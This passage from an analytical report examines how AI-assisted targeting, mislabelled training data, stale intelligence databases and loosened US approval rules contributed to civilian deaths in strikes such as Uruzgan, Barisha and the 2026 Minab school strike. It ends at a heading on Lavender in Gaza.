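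### What correct detection would have changed

Better software might have prevented the detection errors in Uruzgan, but other mistakes there came from misinterpreting accurate observations.

| Observation | Interpretation before the strike | What was true | Could better detection have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects resembling rifles | Armed fighters | The passengers had no weapons | Yes |
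| Passengers' sex | No females | Women were on board | Yes |
| Children | Adolescents old enough to fight | Children were on board | Partly |
| Prayer at dawn | A sign of the Taliban | An ordinary daily prayer | No |
| Vehicles travelling together before dawn | Taliban reinforcements | Hazaras seeking safety in numbers | No |
| Turn to the west | An outflanking move | The vehicles were moving away from Khod | No |

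The errors in the first two rows mattered a great deal. Without a report of weapons, the troops would have had a much weaker case under their rules of engagement. Software that reliably showed unarmed men and women might have saved everyone in the vehicles.

For the last three rows, the crew already knew what a perfect detector would have reported: that people were praying, that the vehicles were travelling together and which way they were going. A confidence score of 99 per cent for "group praying" would have given them no information about who was praying. It might even have made the mistaken interpretation look better supported.

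Correct detection would also have helped less if the passengers had really been carrying rifles. Hazaras crossing Taliban territory had good reason to carry a few for protection. Software would have been right to flag the rifles, but the passengers would still have been civilians. In that case, Cowan's remark about weapons in Afghanistan would have been more useful than a clearer picture.

### Weddings and celebratory gunfire

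Weddings can look hostile from the air because they involve crowds, lines of vehicles and, in some places, guests who fire into the sky. In July 2002 an American gunship attacked villages in Uruzgan during a wedding celebration and killed dozens of people. Afghan witnesses said that guests had been firing in celebration, but US Central Command concluded that anti-aircraft guns had fired on coalition aircraft. Both accounts include gunfire, so to settle the dispute a sensor would have had to establish not only that shots were fired but also what kind of weapon was firing, and at what.

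A more recent strike on a wedding is often mentioned alongside such cases, but its cause is still unclear. On the evening of 1 September 2026, in the coastal town of Kuhestak in southern Iran, explosions hit a house where women and children were waiting for a bride and groom. The Korea Times' *Iranian town mourns after strikes kill 5 at wedding celebration* (2026) attributes the attack to US strikes, which also damaged a communications tower, and reports five dead and more than 60 wounded. Vice President JD Vance said the attack was under investigation.

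The house stood about 135 metres from the tower, which was reportedly the target. Aaj Tak's *बिखरे पड़े थे जूते, लोगों के चिथड़े उड़े* (2026) reports that Reuters showed images of the damage to four weapons experts. Three considered a direct hit by an American weapon more likely, and one pointed out that a weapon can miss its target. Tehran Times' *Kuhestak mourns victims of deadly strike on wedding* reports that the United States has said it aimed its strikes in the area at military assets, including communications facilities.

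A direct hit could have happened because the weapon went astray, staff entered the wrong coordinates, or someone selected the house. None of the published evidence shows that anyone mistook the wedding for a hostile gathering, so Kuhestak cannot yet count as a case of misreading a local custom.

Local custom may still have affected the number of casualties. Weddings in the area traditionally have separate parties for women and men. About 150 women were in the house and the men were in another building some 50 metres away, according to Mediafax's *S-au adunat la nuntă, dar au venit bombele în locul mirilor*. If planners were aiming at the tower and assumed that the house nearby held an ordinary family, they would have greatly underestimated how many people a stray weapon could hit.

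### Age and sex as stand-ins for combatant status

"Military-aged male" describes someone's apparent age and sex, but it can easily come to mean "fighter". In Uruzgan, the drone crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" until a screener reported a possible weapon. After that they regularly used the abbreviation "MAM". When the screeners reported a child helping one of the men, the pilot said this made the child guilty.

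In many wars most fighters are men, so sex and age carry some information about who is a fighter, but most men of fighting age may still be civilians. In the earlier example of a district of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters. If men of fighting age make up a quarter of the population and include 95 of the fighters, then just under 4 per cent of these 2,500 men are fighters and about 96 per cent are civilians.

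Youth doesn't reliably show that someone is a civilian, either. The ground commander told McHale that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12, and a child who takes a direct part in hostilities can lose protection from attack. The air coordinator said that a "military-age male" could be as young as 13, which extended the category to some of the people it was supposed to exclude. The fact that some children fight was not evidence that these children were fighting.

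The assumption that the passengers were men also affected how the crew interpreted what they saw. Holder quotes remarks in the transcript about "short dudes" and men wearing jewellery like girls. The crew had noticed signs of women and children, but treated those signs as oddities in a group of men.

McHale recommended that the military stop using the term because it implied that all adult males were combatants. Senior Special Forces officers objected, but General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, agreed with McHale. Geographical Imaginations notes that the journalist Nick Turse found the term and the thinking behind it still in use in 2013.

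Such assumptions can enter an AI system through the labels on its training data. A person labelling drone video can often judge whether someone looks like an adult man, but usually cannot see whether he belongs to an armed group. If the available labels are "military-aged male", "woman" and "child", the labeller has to record a military judgement along with a physical description. A model trained on these labels will repeat that judgement.

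Records of past strikes could create a worse problem if they count civilians as enemies. An anonymous US intelligence source told The Intercept that the military counted a man killed in a strike as an enemy unless evidence proved otherwise. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 60 of them fighters, and investigators can prove that only five of the other 40 were civilians. Under this rule, the records would list 95 enemies. A model that labelled every man a fighter would match the records 95 per cent of the time but be right only 60 per cent of the time. The account rests on one source and does not show that any developer has trained a targeting system on such records.

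Early reports can also be wrong even when better evidence is available. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says the Uruzgan inquiry criticised the special operations headquarters for at first refusing to report probable civilian deaths, although drone video showed women and children at the scene. A dataset built from the first reports would have mislabelled the passengers.

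A model can learn to rely on an unintended stand-in for what it is meant to predict. Devitt (2022) describes a model trained on scans of Covid patients, some of whom were standing and some lying down. The sickest patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict serious illness from a patient's position. A targeting model could learn to use sex or clothing in the same way. Its test score would not reveal the problem if the test data contained the same pattern.

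Devitt also warns that if developers put most of their effort into labelling military objects and little into labelling protected ones, the system will not prioritise civilians and humanitarian sites. A model with twelve categories of military vehicle and none for wedding cars or water tankers can only label these as military or leave them unlabelled. Adding civilian categories would help, but the model still could not determine whether a particular man is a fighter.

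### Attempts to supply cultural knowledge

Armed forces have often turned to local partners to explain what they see. Partners may know the roads, speak the language and recognise when something is out of place. In Uruzgan, however, the Afghan forces with the most local experience supported the wrong interpretation. They reported that Taliban reinforcements had come down at night with lights on. This may have been true, but it did not establish how often other people made the same journey, or why. The partners were also in danger that night, when intercepted messages referred to an impending attack.

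Cowan had arrived in Afghanistan only the month before and had little experience of targeting, yet he correctly judged that a few rifles meant little. He only needed to know how common guns were, which did not require a deep knowledge of Afghan society. However, his advice never reached the officer who authorised the strike. The drone had been watching the vehicles for more than three hours, so there had been time to consult someone, but nobody called the lawyer until after 7.35 a.m.

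The US Army tried to supply such knowledge on a much larger scale through its Human Terrain System. From 2007 to 2014, the programme attached small teams, including social scientists, to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. The teams interviewed local people and advised commanders on matters such as tribal relations, land disputes and economic needs. Supporters, including the anthropologist Montgomery McFate, argued that soldiers who understood a population would use less force against it.

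Many anthropologists opposed the programme. In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association formally disapproved of it. The board argued that people in a war zone could not freely consent to an interview with a researcher working alongside armed troops. It also warned that commanders could use the information to select targets, and that local people elsewhere might suspect anthropologists of working for the military. These objections apply even if the advice is accurate. A map of family ties that helps a commander avoid a wedding could also be used to find a wanted man's cousin.

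The programme's record is hard to judge. Some commanders valued their teams, but that does not show whether the advice prevented mistaken strikes. The Army also had difficulty recruiting social scientists who knew the region and its languages. The teams' main task was to advise on relations with the population, and an adviser who spends weeks interviewing villagers may be no help to a drone crew with ten minutes to interpret a convoy.

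The anthropologists' objections still apply if a force stores cultural knowledge in a database for software to search. An interviewee who explains when villagers irrigate cannot know whether the answer will protect farmers or help identify someone who digs at the wrong time. General facts about farming seasons, markets and festivals carry less of this risk than records about named families, and would have been enough for the two valleys in the example above.

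### When culture becomes a stereotype

The people involved in the Uruzgan strike already held many beliefs about Afghan culture. They believed that Taliban prayed, children were not out before dawn, men hid weapons in their clothes and teenagers fought. The ground commander thought that women and children leaving their villages was a normal sign of an approaching attack. More cultural information could give such a group more reasons to be suspicious.

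Geographical Imaginations makes the related criticism that American counterinsurgency doctrine stressed cultural differences and overlooked similarities. The officers who told McHale that age meant something different in Afghanistan cited differences that made the passengers look more dangerous. They could have found an innocent explanation for the convoy without any special knowledge of Afghanistan, because people in many countries would travel together to cross dangerous territory.

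One way to guard against stereotypes is to ask how often civilians do the things associated with fighters. The Taliban pray at dawn, but if other men in the district pray as often, seeing a man pray is no evidence either way about whether he is a fighter. Asking this can also reveal that a sign is stronger than it looks, such as digging at night in a valley where nobody irrigates at that hour.

Cultural claims also have to be specific enough to check. "Afghans carry guns" is too broad, but someone can find out whether "herders on this road carry rifles when they move their animals in spring" is still true, because it specifies a group, a place and a season. Even a specific claim describes a pattern, so it cannot show that a particular man with a rifle is a herder.

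If the crew had known that the passengers were ethnic Hazaras, they would have had good reason to doubt that the passengers were Taliban. But a rule that treated Hazaras as safe would encourage reviewers to suspect members of other groups, most of whom are also civilians. In Uruzgan, it would have been better to use this knowledge to consider another explanation for the journey, which troops could then have tested by stopping the vehicles.

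## Operational context: time, stale information and the alternatives to striking

A decision to strike depends partly on how long the commander has, how fresh the information is and what else the force could do. Troops could have stopped the Uruzgan convoy because helicopters were available and the vehicles were moving away from the American force. If the same passengers had been a minute away and driving straight at the troops, the headquarters' plan to stop and search the vehicles would have come too late.

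### Urgency and the time available to look

An empty barracks and a mortar crew shelling a patrol may both be lawful targets. Each minute of delay gives the crew time to fire again, while the barracks will still be there next week. A commander may therefore accept more doubt when attacking the mortar crew. But if the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that the men in a courtyard are the crew, the need to act quickly does not raise that chance.

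The value of acting quickly also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a vehicle carrying four people drives towards a checkpoint with four soldiers. If the people are attackers and the soldiers do nothing, all four soldiers will die. A commander who counts every life equally sets both *B*, the value of striking a real target, and *C*, the harm of striking civilians, at 4, so the action threshold is 50 per cent. If the soldiers can get behind a wall, which would save three of them, the strike saves only one more life than taking cover, so *B* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A commander who is 70 per cent sure that the vehicle is hostile should therefore strike if there is no wall, but order the soldiers to take cover if there is one.

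Some deadlines come from the enemy and others from the force's own plans. A headquarters that wants a long list of targets ready by Saturday can postpone the attack or leave a doubtful target off the first day's list. It may have good reasons for its timetable, since a surprise attack can destroy missile launchers before their crews disperse them, but that reason is much weaker for a building, which can't be moved.

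The decision also depends on how long staff can watch the target. If a truck will disappear into a tunnel in 40 seconds, the commander has to decide on the evidence available or let it go. The commander loses less by letting it go if another drone is waiting at the far end. More time to watch helps only if staff use it to look for evidence that could change the decision. The drone crew in Uruzgan watched the convoy for more than three hours and became more confident in a mistaken interpretation. Satellites can photograph a fixed building for years, so staff can rarely claim they had no chance to check it.

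### How quickly information goes out of date

Information about a moving target can become useless within minutes. A truck-mounted rocket launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be nearly 7 kilometres away ten minutes after a drone loses sight of it. A building's coordinates will still be correct in ten years, but different people may be using the building by then.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings on a military target list pass into civilian use each year. If nobody updates the list, the probability that an entry is still correct after *n* years is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is 99 per cent after one year, 95 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten. A force that attacked 200 buildings using ten-year-old entries would hit about 19 that were no longer military. The annual rate is invented, and the real one will vary from place to place. Even at this low rate, though,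 a force that attacks many buildings from an old list is almost certain to make some mistakes.

Old information about a building can be more dangerous to civilians than old information about a launcher, because a missile aimed at a launcher's former position may land on empty ground, while one aimed at a building that has changed hands will hit the new occupants. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) gives the example of the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for which planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

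If the launcher has moved, staff have to find it again, which may take hours and may fail. If the entry for a building is old, they can compare it with a recent satellite image. The result stays useful for far longer than a new location for the launcher would, because the building is unlikely to change again before the attack.

### Civilians nearby and the choice of weapon

The number of civilians near a target can change within hours. A depot beside a market may be surrounded by shoppers at noon, so a commander who is certain about the depot may still have to wait until the market closes. Timing can also limit the harm if the identification is wrong. If staff have mistaken a school for a military store, a night attack will destroy the classrooms but probably kill no children.

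Weapons differ in how late someone can correct a mistake. A drone pilot who guides a missile with a laser can watch the target until the last few seconds and may be able to steer the missile away if a child appears. A cruise missile launched from a ship may fly for many minutes towards coordinates that staff chose earlier. Unless someone is watching the site and can still divert the missile, new information will arrive too late. A cruise missile therefore needs more checking before launch.

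The size of the available weapon also affects the decision. A small warhead might destroy a truck without bringing down the house next to it. If the only aircraft nearby carries a large bomb, the commander can wait for another aircraft, send troops or leave the truck alone. A ranked list that contains only ways to attack leaves out the last two options.

### The vehicle near the Baghdadi raid

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, US forces attacked a vehicle. Three accounts describe different parts of that attack.

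The journalist Katrina Manson first revealed Maven's role in her book *Project Maven*, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). As *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the episode, most American surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. This account does not show that the software identified the people in the vehicle as fighters.

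Barakat, a survivor and 35-year-old father of five, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee and pumpkin seeds. His friends were driving him home when helicopters appeared and the vehicle came under fire. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He had no way of knowing how the Americans had found them.

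The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the attack, but it never released the results. The rejection alone is not evidence that the men were fighters, and without those results nobody outside the military can compare its evidence with Barakat's testimony.

Manson's account and Barakat's can both be true. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle full of farm workers, and the error was then to treat them as a threat. The commander may also have had very little time. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 36 seconds. But Shabibi reports only that this one was heading south through the village, so it may not have been approaching the troops.

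A vehicle near a raid can be more suspicious than it would have been an hour earlier, because residents who hear shooting are likely to stay away. That reasoning does not apply to people who are unaware of the raid, as Shabibi reports was the case for Barakat and his friends. A force with enough time might fire a warning shot, block the road or watch whether the vehicle turns, but one with only half a minute may have to choose between shooting and taking cover.

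Maven brought the vehicle to the commander's attention. If the vehicle had been carrying gunmen, the detection might have saved American lives. If Barakat's account is correct, it was carrying two farm workers, who might have driven home unnoticed if Maven had not detected it.

### The strike on the school at Minab

American staff preparing to attack Iran in 2026 faced the opposite problem from the one at Barisha. One of their targets, a building in the southern town of Minab, had stood in the same place for years, but their information about it was roughly a decade old.

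On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to that report, US Central Command (Centcom) created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

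The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's main military forces, according to Military Times. The base was a lawful target. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school that morning and that there were three explosions. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second explosion hit that room. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports two missiles instead of three.

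Reported death tolls also differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's breakdown, SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count, and Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives the figure from Iranian state media.

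| Origin of the count | Where reported | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab prosecutor | DeCamp | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | SAN | 156 | 120 |
| Just Security | Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| UN and Iranian officials | Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
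| Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Many reports describe the school as a girls' school, which is hard to reconcile with the number of boys. One count gives 168 as the total and another gives it as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. Every count with a separate figure for children killed puts it above 100.

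### How the school remained on the target list

The building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. Bloomberg, which examined commercial images, says slightly more cautiously that the new walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and was active on social media. An image from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the yard, according to a CNN report as summarised by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

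At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The database continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

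In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack. Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

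In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a target list and check how each target served the operation's aims. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Two of the databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, contained warnings that some entries on Iranian targets were outdated and needed review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency".

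Analysts had updated some entries before the war began. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order made obvious military sense because missile launchers and aircraft could hit American forces that same day. But information about a launcher can go out of date before a missile reaches it, while one check of the school would have stayed useful for months, so the order left civilians exposed to the errors that were easiest to correct.

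Delay would also have had few drawbacks at this site. Centcom could have attacked the rest of the base on schedule and kept the old building off the target list until someone had examined a recent image. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the strike with the duty to take every feasible step to verify a target, because the building was fixed in place and its civilian use was visible in unclassified images.

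### Competing explanations for the strike

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error in an early explanation, reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said American staff had compiled the target list over decades, and analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to add the school to the database. Staff would normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

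This explanation fits the preliminary inquiry and the satellite record, and it accounts well for the incorrect entry. It accounts less well for the final days before the strike, because the officials were largely describing usual practice. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search public sources on a scale that people cannot. That may be true of software set up to do those things, but Maven was already central to the targeting process and the site was still approved as a target.

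CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders who disregarded the alerts. Such an alert shows only that an entry is old, not that the building has become a school. If many entries carried the same alert, commanders had no particular reason to suspect this one. But they had good reason to expect that some entries were wrong, as in the example of 200 buildings, and that attacking all of them unchecked would probably kill civilians somewhere.

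Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Some users apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the information was sound, when Maven had not checked it in that way. This would be a different failure from believing a mistaken label. In their published accounts, none of the officials says that Maven's computer vision examined the school and labelled it a barracks.

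If the database alerts existed and some Maven users were waiting for Maven to warn them, the users either did not see the alerts or did not act on them. Knowing which would help show whether the display was badly designed or commanders decided to take the risk. Just Security also raises the possibility that software gave the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", but it poses this as a question for investigators and gives no evidence that it happened.

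Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson quoted by the Los Angeles Times said the company was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things that differ from the contract terms. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations even if the officials are right about what Centcom staff expected. The company has since added checks for inconsistent intelligence. This suggests that such checks were technically possible before the strike, but does not show that Palantir had a duty to provide them.

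In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion. It found that the United States directed the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian object, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, and classed the attack as a war crime. The US Department of Defense declined to comment on the report.

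Before CNN reported on the alerts, Just Security considered a war-crimes prosecution unlikely. It argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of this. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic. Human Rights Watch, however, counts serious violations committed recklessly as war crimes. The disagreement is partly about what commanders knew and partly about whether recklessness is enough. CNN's report strengthens the case that commanders knew of a risk, but it cannot settle whether recklessness is enough.

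The Straits Times also reports that, according to the UN mission, the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN attribute the strike to the old classification. Both could have contributed, but if the United States relied on recent intelligence about a commander, stale data would only partly explain the attack.

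President Trump acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. He has said he does not think anyone will be able to establish what happened.

The outdated database entry is the best-supported part of the explanation, with evidence from satellite images, the preliminary inquiry and several news organisations. The claims about ignored alerts and reliance on Maven come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to direct blame elsewhere. Even so, these claims are more likely to add to the database explanation than to replace it, because the entry had been wrong for years before the war and could lead to deaths only once staff used it without checking.

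### The missing civilian harm review

No civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the Minab site. Such a team maps civilian life around targets and proposes less harmful options, and it might have caught the mistake.

The Biden administration had expanded this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. About 200 people once worked on it across the Pentagon, according to ProPublica, whose reporting SAN summarises. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few of the posts.

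The cuts were only part of the reason for the missing review. Officials involved in the inquiry said the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, but commanders were never required to include them.

A review might have saved the school, though Bloomberg's account acknowledges that this is uncertain. A targeting officer who checks whether a building appears in the military database will find the old entry. A review team would instead ask which schools are near the base, and could search maps, websites and business listings. The school appeared in public sources of this kind. Even if the team had accepted the building's old classification, it might have come across the school's name and asked where it was.

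The number of targets is a reason for doubt, because ten people could not have examined more than 1,000 sites closely in a few days. But they could have prioritized old database entries for fixed targets in towns, which would have included Minab. One person had much less chance of doing this, even if commanders had asked.

Even if staff had removed the school from the target list, a correct map of the area would still have been useful, because the base next door would have remained a lawful target less than 100 yards from classrooms. Planners could have considered attacking the base when the children were at home, using smaller weapons, or striking only the buildings furthest from the school. Because they had recorded the school as part of the base, they had no reason to consider these precautions for the children's sake.

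### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon assigned its full investigation to a general from outside Centcom. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April 2026 and that Centcom has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed by the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Cohen's sources say that the military did not order a standard review of all the intelligence about the strike. The US military assesses battle damage in up to three stages. Staff completed the first two within a week and found that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the images and other intelligence about a strike. That work had not begun by early July. One source thought that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the agency's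 assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which had contradicted Trump's claims of success. The US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

The delay could affect later strikes. Centcom restricted investigators' interview findings to a handful of officers while American forces were still attacking targets in Iran. Cohen's sources said the information could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. If another former military building was still on the list under an old classification, staff outside that group would have known less about how such an error goes unnoticed.

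In October 2026, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials described the investigation as nearly complete, but the Pentagon said it was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also sought its release. The report had not been published by early December 2026.

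## Political context: who may approve a strike and what harm is accepted

Governments seldom tell their officers what probability of being right justifies a strike. They set this threshold indirectly, through the certainty they demand, the civilian deaths they will accept and the rank of the person who must approve. When these limits change, the same automated recommendation can lead to a different decision within a month, even if nothing has changed on the ground.

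### How a government sets the threshold

American orders on civilian harm have used the phrases "near certainty" and "reasonable certainty" without giving a percentage for either. Suppose officers take them to mean 95 and 80 per cent. If software flags a man walking alone across a field, and there is an 89 per cent chance that he is a fighter, officers may strike him under "reasonable certainty" but not under "near certainty". The standards are about harm to civilians, but they also limit mistakes of identity, because a man wrongly flagged as a fighter is a civilian.

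A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. American commanders used such values in Iraq and Afghanistan. With a cut-off of five, a colonel could approve a strike that staff expect to kill four civilians, but would have to refer a strike expected to kill eight to a general, who could still approve it. Being below the cut-off does not make a strike lawful, since four deaths may still be excessive for a minor target.

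A cut-off also applies to each strike separately. If the colonel approves 100 strikes, each forecast to kill four civilians, the expected total is 400 civilian deaths, and the general has not reviewed any of the strikes. Software that finds targets faster can raise this total without any single strike exceeding the cut-off.

The approval level matters most for targets that will soon disappear. If only the White House can approve a strike and it needs six hours to decide, forces cannot strike a truck that will leave before then. Senior officials may know about peace talks that a colonel does not, but they usually know the target only from a summary.

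### American rules inside and outside war zones

In May 2013 the Obama administration issued *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), better known as the Presidential Policy Guidance, which covered strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". Utah Public Radio (2016) lists its main conditions for lethal force: near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt, and an assessment that capture was not feasible. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Signals Possible Airstrikes in Somalia* (2017), several agencies also had to vet each proposal, and officials had to make the case that the target threatened the United States.

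Looser rules applied in areas of active hostilities. Long War Journal's *US military to actively target Shabaab in Somalia* lists these areas under Obama as Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and, for part of 2016, Libya. Commanders there needed only "a reasonable certainty" that no civilians would be hurt, according to Good Morning America.

In March 2017 President Trump added southern Somalia to the list for 180 days. The United States was fighting al-Shabaab there, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. Common Dreams (2017) reported that commanders could now attack people solely because they believed them to be al-Shabaab fighters, without vetting by other agencies. Commanders could also accept some bystander deaths if these were necessary and proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with reasonable certainty that no civilians would be hurt. The government never published the directive.

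Rules that allow attacks based on membership alone change the question a reviewer has to answer. Suppose software flags 100 people, of whom 89 are fighters and 20 pose a specific threat to Americans. If the rules allow strikes only on people who pose such a threat, 20 per cent of the flags are correct. If membership is enough, 89 per cent are correct, though the software and its output are the same.

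The new rules did not have to change every decision. General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, no longer needed White House clearance but told journalists he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

Later in 2017 Trump replaced the 2013 guidance altogether, and President Biden replaced Trump's rules in 2022. The table compares the four sets of rules.

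| Rules | Who may be attacked | Required certainty that no civilians will be hurt | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | Lawful targets who threaten the United States | Near certainty | Senior officials, after several agencies have vetted the proposal |
| Somalia as an area of active hostilities, March 2017 | Suspected al-Shabaab fighters | Reasonable certainty | Military commanders |
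| Trump's 2017 rules, in force again since January 2025 | Targets belonging to approved groups | Near certainty, unless an approved plan varies it | Whoever the plan names |
| Biden's 2022 rules | People the president has approved by name, with exceptions | Near certainty, with exceptions | The president |

Near certainty appears in three of the four, so the wording of the standard explains little of the difference between them. The exceptions and approval levels matter more. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) allows an agency to propose "a persistent campaign", state how often it expects to strike and say who may approve each attack. The agency's plan need not distinguish senior figures from other targets, and it can depart from the near-certainty standard if the agency justifies the departure and wins approval. The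 government has not disclosed which departures it approved.

Biden's rules, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, also allowed exceptions with the president's approval. Otherwise, forces needed near certainty that the person they were about to strike was the one the president had approved as a target. A detector that flags unknown men with rifles is of limited use under such a rule because it cannot tell who they are. Under a plan that covers any member of an armed group, a man it flags can become a target much more easily.

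Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive the next month that eased limits on airstrikes and special forces raids and let commanders target a wider range of people. Senior officers no longer needed White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. A defence official told Air Force Times, in *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), that the old process had been too slow for targets that might soon disappear.

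Hegseth described the change as "untying the hands of warfighters", in remarks that the 315th Airlift Wing published. He still wanted four-star officers or the defense secretary to make such decisions. A White House spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the administration would not tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy" (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*).

American forces carried out 10 airstrikes against al-Shabaab and the Islamic State group in Somalia in 2024, according to an official quoted in The War Zone's *Rapid Strike on Smuggling Ship Off Africa Highlights Increased Authorities*. In 2025 they carried out 124, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). A spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase to the directive. The officials who spoke to The War Zone also pointed to growing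 activity by both groups, so the directive may not be the only cause.

An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president the investigation covered. The investigation linked civilian harm to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm is acceptable. Its data came from a group that records civilian casualties, so strikes that killed only fighters may be under-represented, and the ratio for Trump's second term covers only a short period.

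### Lavender in Gaza

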